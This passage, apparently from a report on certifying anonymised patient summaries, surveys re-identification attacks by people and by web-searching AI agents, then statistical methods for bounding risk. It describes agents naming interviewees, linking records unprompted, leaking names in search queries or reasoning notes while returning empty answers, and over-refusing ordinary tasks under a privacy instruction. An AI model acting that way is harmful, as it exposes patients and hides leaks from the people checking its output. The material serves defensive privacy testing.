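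The attackers used details that Safe Harbor doesn't restrict, such as the number of bedrooms and bathrooms. They matched these to county property records, which cost $35 for one community, and then looked up the residents on a people-search website. In that community, they correctly named eight of the 32 participants. In the other two communities, which had 18 participants in total, they found no reliable matches because the homes were too alike or the property records were too poor. Replacing exact birth years with ranges of 10 or 20 years reduced the number of correct names from eight to one.

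The choice of outside source explains much of the gap between 0.013 percent and 25 percent. The HHS team matched only demographic details, which Safe Harbor was designed to make less identifying. Sweeney and colleagues used a register of details that the rule does not cover. They also knew which three communities the data came from, which had about 3,000 adults in all. That advantage is realistic for a hospital agent's summary, because its readers usually know where the hospital is.

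The attackers' error rates also matter. Only two of the HHS team's 20 suspected matches were correct, so an attacker who could not check them would mostly have named the wrong people. In the Californian community, eight of 11 unique matches were correct, so an attacker could have acted on them without checking.

### The attack on a certified trial report

*Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* (Branson et al., 2020) describes the closest precedent for testing certified prose. The clinical study report it tested covered a trial of an eye drop for diabetic patients after cataract surgery, and included medical histories and narratives of adverse events. Before the test, a team from Privacy Analytics generalised or removed details until the report met the 0.09 threshold.

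A separate American firm, Good Research, then tried to name the 500 patients from the United States. It searched social media, death records, voter lists, hospital discharge data and regulators' reports of adverse events. It also considered freedom-of-information requests and recruiting the participants again. Only two kinds of source produced suspected matches:

| Source | Patients | Details that fitted | Confidence in each match |
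|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1 | Surgery date, location, symptoms, probable diabetes | 20–39% |
| Reddit | 1 | Surgery date, age, gender, diabetes | 0–19% |
| Death records | 3 | Age, date of death, probable ethnicity | 0–19% |
| Death records | 1 | Age, location, details of death, probable diabetes | 20–39% |

Nobody verified the six matches. The drug company held only coded data, so to check them it would have had to ask the clinics that treated the patients. If the confidence scores are about right, perhaps one of the six was correct. The attack took 145 hours, excluding project management, or about 24 hours for each suspected match. Branson and colleagues conclude that the agencies' method can protect patients adequately.

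If every patient had a risk of 0.09, attackers who tried all 500 would be expected to name about 45 correctly. This team named at most six, which is encouraging. But its 145 hours come to only about 17 minutes per patient, compared with half a day per person in the survey attack by Elliot and colleagues. The test shows that a quick search of the whole group finds little, but it is weaker evidence about what an attacker could find by spending a week on one patient.

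The average also obscures the higher risk to the most exposed patients. Five people died during the trial, and the attackers found a possible name for four of them. A death is a rare event that leaves a public record. A veterinarian's sudden absence during lambing season in a farming county is also rare, though perhaps only her clients would remember it. Diabetes and cataracts are common, whereas Q fever is rare, and Branson and colleagues doubt that their result would hold for a rare disease.

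The paper's authors had ties to Novartis, which owned the trial's sponsor, to Privacy Analytics, and to the attacking firm. The anonymisers were also unusually skilled. By the paper's count, only 10 percent of the dossiers published under EMA's policy used a quantitative method like this one, and another 61 percent relied on qualitative judgements of risk, which the test didn't examine.

For tests without verification, the paper also suggests assuming that 23 percent of suspected matches are correct. A certifier shouldn't use this average, because it includes two figures from the survey attack, 6 in 50 and 14 in 50, that are shares of the people the attackers looked for rather than of the matches they claimed. Using openly available information, those attackers attempted only nine matches, eight of which included the right person. A hospital rarely needs to assume a rate, because it knows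 who its patients are and can check every name its testers propose.

### Two readings of the record

The famous failures may show only that untreated data are unsafe. This mostly holds for Weld, AOL and Netflix, whose data would all have failed Safe Harbor, but the edX file and the Californian homes are harder to explain this way. The argument also risks becoming circular, since critics can usually find some flaw in a file after an attack succeeds and then say that nobody had treated it properly, whereas a certificate has to be reliable before anyone knows whether an attack will work.

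On the other reading, published attacks are a small and unrepresentative part of what happens. El Emam and colleagues mention an anecdote about a banker who used loan applications to find borrowers in a cancer registry, and someone who did that would be unlikely to publish it. But they also note a bias in the opposite direction, because researchers are less likely to attempt or publish an attack that finds nobody. We can't estimate the rate of real-world identification from published attacks without knowing how many successful and failed attacks went unreported.

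The evidence shows that careful treatment makes attacks much less productive. Safe Harbor redaction cut the matches in Maine from 69 to eight, and wider birth-year ranges cut those in California from eight to one. The success rate of 0.013 percent comes from one hospital's records and one marketing file, so the evidence doesn't support using it as a general rate. For prose treated to meet a numerical threshold, there is little public evidence beyond a single report on a common condition.

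Human tests also depend on how much time an attacker must spend. Praxagora's *Assessing the real risks of re-identifying patient data* reports Barth-Jones's prediction that a malicious snoop would do better to hire a private detective or search the target's rubbish than to combine public records. That view was reasonable when each doubtful match took 24 hours of skilled work, but it is much weaker once an AI agent can do the searching.

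## Testing with AI agents that search the web

The human team that attacked the eye-drop trial report spent about 24 hours on each suspected match. In Li (2026), *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, an AI agent with web search tried to trace interviews to their speakers, and each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. The agent follows much the same steps as a human intruder, but it is fast and cheap enough that a certifier can test every output before release and a recipient can attack every output afterwards.

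### The Anthropic interviews

On December 4, 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which its model Claude asked people how they use AI at work. According to Anthropic (2025), 1,000 came from the general workforce, 125 from creative professions and 125 from science, and all had agreed to the release. Anthropic had redacted some of the details that could identify them.

Li studied the scientists' interviews. Scientists describe their projects in distinctive terms and publish the results under their own names, so an agent can try to match an interview to a publication. A language model found that 24 of the 125 interviews mentioned a published work, and an agent then searched for those works. Li compared the details and confirmed that the agent had found the right publication for six interviews. Some of these publications were theses, which identify the speaker because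 they have only one author. A joint paper only narrows the search to its authors. Several speakers revealed the identifying details gradually, in response to the interviewer's follow-up questions, rather than in any single answer.

Li told Anthropic within a day of the release and suggested withdrawing the interviews. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the publication of raw transcripts, calling the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". A spokesperson quoted in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026) added that the company follows rigorous protocols where research participants expect anonymity. But the interview script for the general workforce had assured people that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them, which many would take as a promise of anonymity. For a later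 interview study, Anthropic removed identifying details before its researchers analysed the responses, and staff checked the quotations again before publishing them.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research in the same interviews. Their agent named 11 people. The researchers judged nine names correct and rejected two because the interview contradicted the person's academic profile. Li later returned to the data with Jianing Wen, and in *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) they ran an agent on all 1,250 interviews. An agent searches differently each time, so they accepted a name only if it came up in at least three of four runs, which left 43 matches.

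| Study | Interviews attacked | What counted as a match | Matches | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned a publication | The right publication | 6 | 25% |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | The right person | 9 | 27% |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | The same person in three of four runs | 43 | 3.4% |

The rates differ mainly because the researchers counted different groups of people. In separate studies, Li and Lermen et al. tried to identify only the scientists most likely to have left a public trail. As shares of all 125 scientists, their results are about 5 and 7 percent. Wen and Li's 3.4 percent also covers more than a thousand people in other jobs, most of whom have no published work for an agent to find.

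The 3.4 percent is an average risk. A hospital that quoted it would pass even the strictest common threshold, 0.05, although the 43 people counted in that figure apparently have very little protection. All three counts are also uncertain because the real names are not public. If an agent made the same mistake in three runs, the mistake would pass Wen and Li's check.

### What changes when the intruder is an agent

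Lermen and colleagues argue that language models mostly use clues a skilled investigator would also notice, but have lowered the cost of using them. Their agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile. At that price, many people might trace a veterinarian out of curiosity, which few would do if it took days. Safeguards built into the models offer limited protection because each step of an attack (summarising, searching and comparing) looks like ordinary work.

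An agent also doesn't need a program written for the data. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the Netflix attack on pools of 1,000 subscribers. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a plain description of the task and two of a subscriber's ratings, with errors added. It found the right record 79 percent of the time, compared with 56 to 60 percent for the original purpose-built method. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 found it 53 percent of the time, so the measured risk depends on which model is used as the attacker.

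The researchers also returned to the AOL search histories, from which reporters had identified one user in 2006. They discarded histories in which people had searched for their own names, and picked 40 of the rest that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. An agent with web search named ten people, and public evidence supported each name.

A large population protects people less than one might expect. Lermen and colleagues removed names and links from accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, then had language models search for the accounts of 987 people using their LinkedIn profiles. They set the system's confidence threshold so that 90 percent of its answers would be right. The system found 68 percent of the people when searching 1,000 accounts and 55 percent when searching 89,000. A version of the Netflix method adapted to job details found 0.1 percent.

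The models could work from ordinary comments, without more structured data. In another test, the researchers split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets and tried to match each user across them. Again, 90 percent of the proposed matches were correct. At that level of accuracy, they matched 3 percent of the users who mentioned one film in both sets and 48 percent of those who mentioned ten or more.

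An agent that searched the open web for 338 Hacker News users named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly. These users may have been easier to find than most. They had posted links to their LinkedIn profiles, so they probably weren't hiding, and the researchers had left in details such as employers. In two smaller groups of Reddit users, the agent found between 25 and 52 percent.

### AgentDoxx: 822 people whose names are known

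To measure success properly, a tester needs texts whose subjects are known. Wen and Li published such a collection, AgentDoxx, in October 2026. They started with 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum and linked to web pages about themselves. A language model used those pages to write an invented interview with each person, in the style of Anthropic's interviews, and reviewers redacted the direct identifiers. Human judges could not tell the invented interviews from real ones.

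The researchers tested 15 configurations, each combining a model and a reasoning setting, with or without web search. They told every configuration to identify the interviewee. Those with web search could make up to ten searches, but got no results from the forum where the researchers had found the subjects.

The five best configurations named the right person in 47.0 to 48.3 percent of the interviews. Two of them used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider's safeguards. Longer searches didn't reliably improve accuracy, which was almost the same across the five even though their average times ranged from 41 to 258 seconds per interview.

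An answer could list several names and counted as correct if any of them was right, which meant that many of the listed names were wrong. For the six strongest configurations with search, only 18 to 45 percent of the names were correct. But among the names the models marked as high-confidence, 89 to 97 percent were correct. This weakens the argument that a few correct guesses are harmless when hidden among many wrong ones, because an attacker can act on the high-confidence names and discard the rest.

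Three open-weight models identified between 15 and 28 percent of the people without searching, using only what they had learned in training. A fourth, older model identified 2.8 percent. A certifier therefore can't assume that a text is safe because its subject is hard to find with a search engine today. A model may have been trained on a relevant page that has since been deleted.

Agents that did search had the most difficulty finding the right page. Once the person's name appeared in a search result, the agents gave the correct name 91 percent of the time, but even the best configuration turned up the name for only 53 percent of the people. On average, the configurations confidently and correctly named 51 percent of the professors but only 6 percent of the actors. Wen and Li attribute this difference to professors' publicly indexed affiliations and publications, which together point to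 one person, while many actors share the same film credits. A veterinarian who is on a state register and has a practice website is probably more like the professors than the actors.

All 822 subjects have a public web presence, and 350 of them are journalists, filmmakers, or company heads and founders. The results are therefore more useful for comparing attackers and defences than for estimating identification rates in the general population. A hospital, for example, can't assume that an agent would name 48 percent of its patients.

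### Which defences reduce the risk

Wen and Li tested six defences on 143 of the interviews against 12 configurations. They chose only interviews in which at least one of the 12 had already named the right person, so the identification rates start high.

| Defence | Average success of 12 attackers | Most successful attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Masking names | 62.0% | 85.3% |
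| Masking names, then paraphrasing | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Paraphrasing passages that a trained model marks as identifying | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Deleting those passages | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Telling the attacking model to protect privacy | 21.6% | 58.0% |

After Microsoft's Presidio masked the names, which is the usual way to prepare text for publication, at least one attacker could still identify 85.3 percent of the people. Presidio changed less than half a percent of the characters because most of the clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a role mentioned with a project and a time period. Detection tools missed the veterinarian's job for the same reason.

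Deleting marked passages worked much better, although it removed only 2.6 percent of the characters. A small model marked the passages, using what it had learned from records of earlier attacks, including the phrases that agents had searched for. A hospital could do the same with its own test attacks, so that each failed test improves the next round of editing.

Replacing true details with false ones stopped all 12 attackers on 44 of the 143 interviews. On other interviews, some attackers noticed the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and kept the right candidate.

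The instruction to protect privacy has the lowest average in the table. Unlike a treatment of the text, however, it works only if the attacker's software includes it, and an attacker can leave it out. It also failed with some models, and one configuration still named the right person 58 percent of the time.

### Rewriting text to resist a searching agent

Li, Wen and Li (2026) test a more elaborate method in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, first posted in May 2026. They attacked all 1,250 Anthropic interviews and kept the 53 for which they could verify a match to one person or to a small group, such as a paper's authors. This standard is looser than the one used for the 43 matches. They then treated the 53 interviews in various ways and had three web-searching agents attack the treated versions.

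The AURA method first uses a web-searching model to read the interview and list the kinds of detail that could identify this particular speaker. It adds these to eight standard ones, such as age, location and occupation. A language model masks the passages that reveal the listed details, and another model writes several vaguer replacements for only those passages. AURA then picks the version that reveals the least about the speaker. If versions tie, it picks the one that loses the least information.

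To measure usefulness, the researchers paired each fact about who the speaker was with each fact about how the speaker used AI. A pair counted as kept only if a reader could still recover both facts.

| Treatment | Identified by the three agents, out of 53 | Pairs of facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
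| An earlier method of repeated rewriting | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA with the eight standard kinds of detail | 3–14 | 72.7–74.7% |
| AURA with kinds of detail added for each interview | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |

The detailed instructions protected people less than the brief ones, probably because they also required the model to change the interview as little as possible. A hospital that asks its agent to "anonymise this but keep the clinical meaning" may also get weaker protection.

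Adding details specific to each interview to the fixed list reduced identifications with little or no loss of usefulness. This supports the earlier point about the sheepdog trial, that a fixed list misses whatever is peculiar to one person. But human judges found a false statement in about 13 percent of the passages AURA rewrote, counting only those on which they reached a verdict. In one example, AURA wrote that someone close to finishing a doctorate had "recently finished a research project". A similar error in a patient summary could make a continuing treatment appear completed.

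The results also depended heavily on the attacker. With one version of AURA, Google's Gemini 3 Flash identified none of the 53 people, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini identified seven from the same texts. A hospital that tested only with Gemini would have missed those seven. Even a result of 0 out of 53 is compatible with a true identification rate of up to 6.7 percent, which is above the 5 percent threshold. Repeating an attack on the same day changed the outcome for up to two of 17 interviews.

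A certifier should therefore use several attackers, run each more than once, and record the models, search tools and dates. The next section explains how to turn the resulting counts into a limit on the risk. AURA does not guarantee such a limit, and a stronger model may succeed where all three of these agents failed.

### Identifying someone during an ordinary task

In all the tests so far, someone had set out to find the speaker. Ko and colleagues also tested models when nobody was trying to identify anyone. They gave the models two invented tables of ten records each, one anonymised, with exactly one person in both. In the harmless version of the task, the user asked an ordinary question that required both tables, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more.

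| Model | Linked the person during a harmless task | The same, with a privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 77% | 7% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 0% |

The privacy instruction lowered models' completion rate on the harmless tasks by 5 to 10 percentage points. The drop was larger when the user named a person and asked the model to find that person's record for a plausible reason, such as investigating fake reviews. With the instruction, Claude 4.5 completed 45 percent of these tasks instead of 99 percent, largely because it refused too often.

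Ten-row tables with a guaranteed match are much easier than real records, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often a hospital's agent would do this. In a more realistic test, the researchers gave a web-searching agent 30 ChatGPT conversations from their own group, with names and email addresses masked. The agent correctly named one of at most 12 possible users by combining clues about the person's workplace, research and schedule.

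This means that a recipient who isn't an intruder could still identify a patient. A farming journalist might ask an agent to add local background to the hospital's summary of the Q fever case, and the agent might add the veterinarian's name. The HIPAA standard depends on whether a recipient *could* identify the patient, whatever the recipient intends. A certifier can test for unintended identification by giving agents ordinary tasks, such as summarising the text or checking its facts, and counting how often a name appears.

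### Search queries and working notes

A hospital can also disclose a patient's identity before its agent writes a final answer, through the agent's search queries or working notes. Many models write such notes, often called a reasoning trace, and some programs display or store them.

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent's web searches alone reveal. The agents answered questions that required both a company's private files and the web, while a second model, the observer, saw only the web queries. With one small model as the agent, the observer worked out at least part of a private fact in 34 percent of the tasks. In the paper's example, an agent searches twice for a shop's growth in online traffic, finds the figure, 15 percent, in a private file, and then searches for something else that involves 15 percent. No single query reveals the growth figure,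 but someone who reads all three can infer it.

An instruction to avoid revealing queries lowered the rate only to 25.5 percent, and its effect varied widely between models. Training the agent only to answer more questions correctly raised the rate to 52 percent. Training that also penalised revealing queries lowered it to 6.5 percent, and the agent still answered more questions than before any training. The files concerned companies, not patients, and the observer saw every query in order, so these figures are not estimates of a hospital's risk. But a search company often sees all the queries from one session.

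When Wen and Li tested the privacy instruction, the models often still identified the person but withheld the name. Of the answers that named nobody, 58 percent still described the person's distinguishing details, and 37 percent came after the person's name had appeared in the search results. One agent included the person's real name in two search queries and then returned an empty answer. Someone who checked only the answer would have passed it, even though the search company had received the name.

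An agent's working notes can also contain sensitive information that its answer leaves out. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) reports that a sensitive conclusion appeared only in the notes in 11 percent of cases. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) found protected personal records only in the notes in 3 to 49 percent of replies, depending on the model. Telling a model to keep personal data out of its notes doesn't solve this. In *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), models told to use placeholders still wrote real personal data in their notes between 19 and 78 percent of the time.

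The certificate should therefore cover the queries and any notes that leave the hospital, or state that the hospital blocks them. The same applies to the test itself, because a hospital that asks a commercial agent to find the patient in an unreleased summary sends the summary to the company that runs the model and the revealing phrases to a search engine. AURA has this weakness too, because its first step gives the untreated text to a model with web search.

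Testing is safer if the hospital starts with an open-weight model on its own computers, with search turned off. If the model names the patient, the text fails without having left those computers. The hospital can then test the texts that pass with an agent that searches the web, under contracts that allow the model and search companies to handle patient data.

### When the agent names the wrong person

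An agent that fails to find the veterinarian may name another livestock vet, whose clients could then hear that she has Q fever. In AgentDoxx, when the searches turned up the right person but the agent settled on a different answer, it named a specific wrong person 81.6 percent of the time. The person wrongly named has no way to prepare, because she may not be a patient of the hospital and has no reason to know that the summary exists.

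Counting only correct identifications can make a defence look better than it is. If the hospital changes "large-animal veterinarian" to "dairy farmer", fewer agents will find the patient, but some may mistake a real dairy farmer in the same county who was ill that spring for the patient. A vaguer description, such as "works with livestock", gives an agent less reason to identify anyone.

The hospital should report how many of the agent's answers gave the correct name, a wrong name or no name. It should also report how many of the wrong names the agent marked as high-confidence, since readers are most likely to believe those. If an edit reduces the number of correct names but increases the number of high-confidence wrong ones, the hospital has shifted some of the harm to people outside its records, and the certifier should ask for a different edit.

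## Turning test results into a statistical guarantee

Suppose a hospital picks 32 of its agent's patient summaries at random and has a web-searching agent attack each one. The attacker doesn't name any patient correctly. Its true success rate may still be above zero, because an attack that works on one summary in fifty would fail on all 32 about half the time. But the hospital can calculate how high the true rate could plausibly be.

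### When every attack fails

Let p be the attacker's true success rate across all the summaries. A single attack fails with probability 1 − p, so n independent attacks all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which such a run of failures would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n above 30 this is close to 3/n, which doctors call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication and might wrongly conclude that it doesn't happen.

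| Limit to support | Attacks needed if all fail | Attacks needed if one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 32 | 51 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 93 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.0001 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

The hospital's 32 failures are therefore just few enough to support a limit of 0.09. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per profile. At that price, 299 attacks would cost at most about $1,200, but 30,000 would cost $30,000 to $120,000.

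The hospital has to choose n before it starts. If it keeps adding attacks until the result looks good, the 95 percent confidence level no longer holds. If it edits its summaries after an attack succeeds, it needs a new sample of the edited ones.

The formula gives a limit of 5.5 percent for the 0 successes in 53 attacks mentioned in the previous section. The 6.7 percent given there is the upper end of a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5 percent chance of error on each side. Either limit is acceptable if the certificate specifies which one it uses.

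### What the limit leaves out

The limit applies to the average risk across patients, so a few patients can face a much higher risk. Suppose the attacker can always name ten of 1,000 patients and none of the others. A random sample of 32 summaries misses all ten about 72 percent of the time. The hospital would then report a limit of 9 percent, which is correct for the average, even though the risk for those ten patients is 100 percent.

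This pattern is common. *Position* (2026), a paper on artificial data sets, cites studies in which the averages looked harmless but the risk was concentrated on rare or unusual records. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024), Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr tested five methods of protecting a model's training data, using records designed to resemble the most vulnerable ones. None protected those records effectively. A hospital can similarly pick out its most unusual summaries, attack every one, and report the results separately from those of the random sample.

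*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European draft guidelines protect every individual but leave open what a test averaged over many records can show about any one person. The hospital could run the same agent 32 times on the veterinarian's summary alone. If no run named her, it could say with 95 percent confidence that the chance of another run naming her is below 9 percent. That claim is specific to her, but it covers only that agent, and her clients might still recognise her.

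The formula also assumes that attacks are independent. Suppose the hospital attacks 300 summaries that describe only 30 patients, ten summaries each. If an agent that can find a patient from one summary can usually find the same patient from the other nine, the hospital has effectively run only 30 tests, and the limit is about 9.5 percent instead of 1 percent. Running an agent ten times on each of 30 summaries creates the same problem for any claim about summaries in general. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for analysing language model tests, cites a finding that accounting for such repetition can more than triple the standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. The simplest solution is to sample patients instead of summaries and count each patient once.

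The limit also doesn't cover other attackers. The 5.5 percent above applies only to Gemini 3 Flash; GPT-5.4-mini named 13 percent of the people from the same texts. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) notes that attacks in general establish only a minimum for how much a release reveals, so a better attack can later overturn the assessment.

A run of failures may even mean that the attacker wasn't working properly. Brännvall and colleagues want testers to try each attack first on cases where the answer is known, then report how small a leak it can detect, whether it tends to err in one direction, and how uncertain the result is. A hospital could test its attacking agent on the 822 AgentDoxx interviews that Wen and Li published. If the agent names only half the people who can be found, a 1 percent limit on its success means that about 2 percent of patients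 could still be findable. This correction assumes that the patients are about as hard to find as the people in the interviews.

### How Conformal Privacy Auditing works

Counting successes ignores how close the failed attacks came. If an agent narrows the field to the veterinarian and one colleague, then picks the colleague, the attack has failed, but the hospital would still want to know. Conformal Privacy Auditing, which Huang and colleagues published in 2026, gives each text a set of people who remain plausible candidates after the attack.

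It adapts conformal prediction, a technique for turning a model's predictions into sets of answers with a known error rate. For an ambiguous photograph, an image classifier might return "fox squirrel, grey fox, marten" instead of a single label. The technique works with any model, even one whose confidence figures are unreliable.

The certifier first specifies the attacker and a list of candidates that includes the true person. The attacker then gives each candidate a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If a model doesn't provide weights, the certifier can ask it the same question several times and use the share of answers that each candidate receives. Here is an invented example with five candidates:

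| Candidate | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| E | 0.08 | 1.00 |

Next, the certifier runs the attacker on *calibration texts*, whose subjects the certifier knows. Each text's score is the running total at its true subject. If the table came from a calibration text about C, the score would be 0.82.

The certifier sorts these scores from smallest to largest and uses one of them as a cutoff. With n calibration texts and 95 percent confidence, the cutoff is the score in position (n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up. For 100 texts, 101 × 0.95 is 95.95, so the cutoff is the 96th score.

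For a new text, the set contains every candidate whose running total is at or below the cutoff. If the table described a new text and the cutoff were 0.85, the set would be A, B and C.

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the texts would not change the probability of any outcome. The new text must therefore be like another draw from the pool that supplied the calibration texts, and the same attacker must score it in the same way. Its true score is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the 101 combined scores. The set contains the true person whenever that score is no higher than the 96th calibration score, which has a probability of at least 96/101, or just over 95 percent.

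The 95 percent is an average over many possible calibration sets. With any one calibration set, the *coverage*, which is the share of future texts whose sets of candidates include the true person, may be higher or lower. With 100 calibration texts, coverage falls between about 91 and 98 percent nine times out of ten. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) suggests about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes.

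It is also an average over texts. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a method with 90 percent coverage that always succeeds for 90 percent of people and never for the other 10 percent. If most patients in the calibration texts have common illnesses, the coverage for people with Q fever could be far from 95 percent.

### How the set shrinks as the attacker learns more

Huang and colleagues tested the method on anonymised European court cases, short biographies and blog posts. Most of their attackers compared the words in a text with the words in each candidate's profile. In some runs, a language model first extracted clues from the text. These are the results at 95 percent confidence:

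| Texts | What the attacker used | First guess correct | Median set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases, 1,268 candidates | Basic case data | 5.2% | 1,268 |
| | Keywords from each case | 97.3% | 1 |
| | Text of each case | 99.4% | 1 |
| Court cases with quasi-identifiers masked | Basic case data | 0.3% | 1,268 |
| | Keywords from each case | 87.2% | 4 |
| | Text of each case | 96.4% | 1 |
| Biographies, 1,000 candidates | Profiles | 36.2% | 264 |
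| | Profiles and clues from a Llama model | 42.0% | 189 |
| Blog posts | One other post by each author | 8.7% | 222 |
| | Three other posts | 14.3% | 210 |
| | Ten other posts | 20.9% | 176 |

The same court cases look perfectly safe against an attacker who has basic case data but almost completely exposed to one who has keywords. Few outsiders would have the text of a case, but a newspaper report could supply many of the keywords. Masking the quasi-identifiers helped against the keyword attacker, though a median set of four is still small.

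This kind of comparison is the method's best use. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (Zhang and Bates, 2026) shows that the average reduction in set size approximately measures the information gained, if the model is accurate and there are enough calibration examples. A hospital could compare how much a stranger and a neighbour narrow the set, or compare two ways of editing a summary against the same attacker. The attackers in the table are probably much weaker than an agent that searches the web, so their set sizes are weak evidence of what such an agent could do.

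### When the attacker or the text changes

Huang and colleagues deliberately broke the exchangeability assumption. They set the cutoff for blog posts using an attacker who had ten other posts by each author. Coverage was 94.0 percent against the same kind of attacker, but with the same cutoff it fell to 83.5 percent when the attacker had only one post per author. The true author was missing from about one set in six, instead of the promised one in twenty.

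Editing the texts also weakens the guarantee. With a cutoff set on ordinary court cases, coverage was 96.5 percent on other ordinary cases but 92.3 percent on the versions with masked quasi-identifiers. A hospital has to calibrate again if it removes more details after calibrating, switches to a new agent model, or sees its patients change with the seasons, as they might during lambing. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) developed versions of conformal prediction that weight some examples more than others, which reduces the loss of coverage when data drift. Huang and colleagues note that such methods need a specific model of the change, which nobody has for an attacker's next prompt or software update.

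In the blog test, the change made the attacker weaker. A stronger attacker could make the published set size badly out of date without reducing coverage. If the hospital reports a set of 200 patients and a recipient's newer agent can narrow the candidates to three, the true patient may well be in both sets, so checking coverage would not reveal the problem.

The candidate list can also omit the true person. If this happens in 10 percent of cases, the guarantee falls from 95 percent to 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5 percent. In one test on descriptions of fictional people, the researchers kept only the attacker's top 50 candidates, which dropped the true person 16 percent of the time and reduced coverage to 84 percent. For the veterinarian, a list of the hospital's patients would be complete, but an outside attacker is more likely to start from a register of livestock vets.

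### Why the set size is not k

A set of 120 people can carry a much higher risk of identification than a k of 120 suggests. Huang and colleagues tested anonymised descriptions of famous people, with about 400 candidates. The median set contained 120 people, but the attacker's first guess was correct 47 percent of the time. A random guess among 120 people would be correct less than 1 percent of the time.

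Both numbers can be right because they measure different things. The attacker ranked the true person first in nearly half the texts, but reaching 95 percent coverage requires a cutoff that also works for harder texts, where the true person was far down the list. Applying that cutoff to the easy texts adds many unlikely candidates to their sets. The guarantee is only that the set probably contains the true person, so the attacker may still be able to pick that person out of a large set.

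k counts people who fit the details equally well, but some members of a conformal set can be much more plausible than others. Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* with two images whose sets are the same size, though the rival labels are much less plausible for one image than for the other.

The set can grow even when the attacker's guesses improve. On descriptions of fictional people, clues from a Llama model raised the attacker's first-guess accuracy from 50 to 60 percent, while the median set size rose from 169.5 to 171. A hospital that looked only at set size would have concluded that the clues made no difference.

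The size of the set also depends on choices unrelated to the patient. For the court cases with masked quasi-identifiers, one attacker's median set contained 19 people at 99 percent confidence, four at 95 percent and one at 90 percent. A certifier who required at least 11 people could therefore make the same texts pass by raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 percent. In another test, asking the language model for clues ten times per text instead of once cut the median set from 120 to 78, although the first guess was correct 49 percent of the time in both cases.

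A poor attacker also produces large sets. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that the guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise, because the method returns sets large enough to contain the right answer at the required rate. With 1,000 candidates and 95 percent confidence, an attacker that assigned scores at random would produce sets of about 950 people, even for a text that included the patient's full name.

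Huang and colleagues state that one divided by the set size is not a probability of re-identification. They nevertheless suggest withholding texts whose sets fall below a minimum size, and compare this rule to guidance that uses the 0.09 threshold. A certifier has good reason to look again at a text with a small set, but shouldn't rely on a large set to justify release or compare one divided by the set size with 0.09.

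The 47 percent doesn't measure real-world risk either, because the attacker knew that the person was on a list of about 400, and the profiles came from the original versions of the same descriptions. In *Textwash* (2022), which introduced these texts, Kleinberg, Davies and Mozes asked human intruders to identify the people described in the anonymised versions. The intruders succeeded in 18.25 percent of cases for the most famous group. They had no list to choose from, but their targets were celebrities, whom a stranger is far more likely to recognise than a hospital patient.

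### What the certificate can claim

The two methods, and the repeated attack on a single summary, support different statements:

| Test | A claim it supports | A claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| 32 failed attacks on randomly chosen patients, one summary each | With 95 percent confidence, this agent would name fewer than 9 percent of the patients in this collection | Every patient's risk is below 9 percent |
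| 32 failed runs on one summary | With 95 percent confidence, another run of this agent would name this patient less than 9 percent of the time | Nobody has more than a 9 percent chance of naming this patient |
| Conformal Privacy Auditing | On average, the set contains the true person for at least 95 percent of texts like these, against this attacker and candidate list | The patient is hidden among 120 people |

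The first claim is the closest to a conventional threshold, but only to the kind that limits average risk. A hospital that has promised a *maximum* risk of 0.09 can't support that promise with a random sample unless the sample includes every summary it intends to release.

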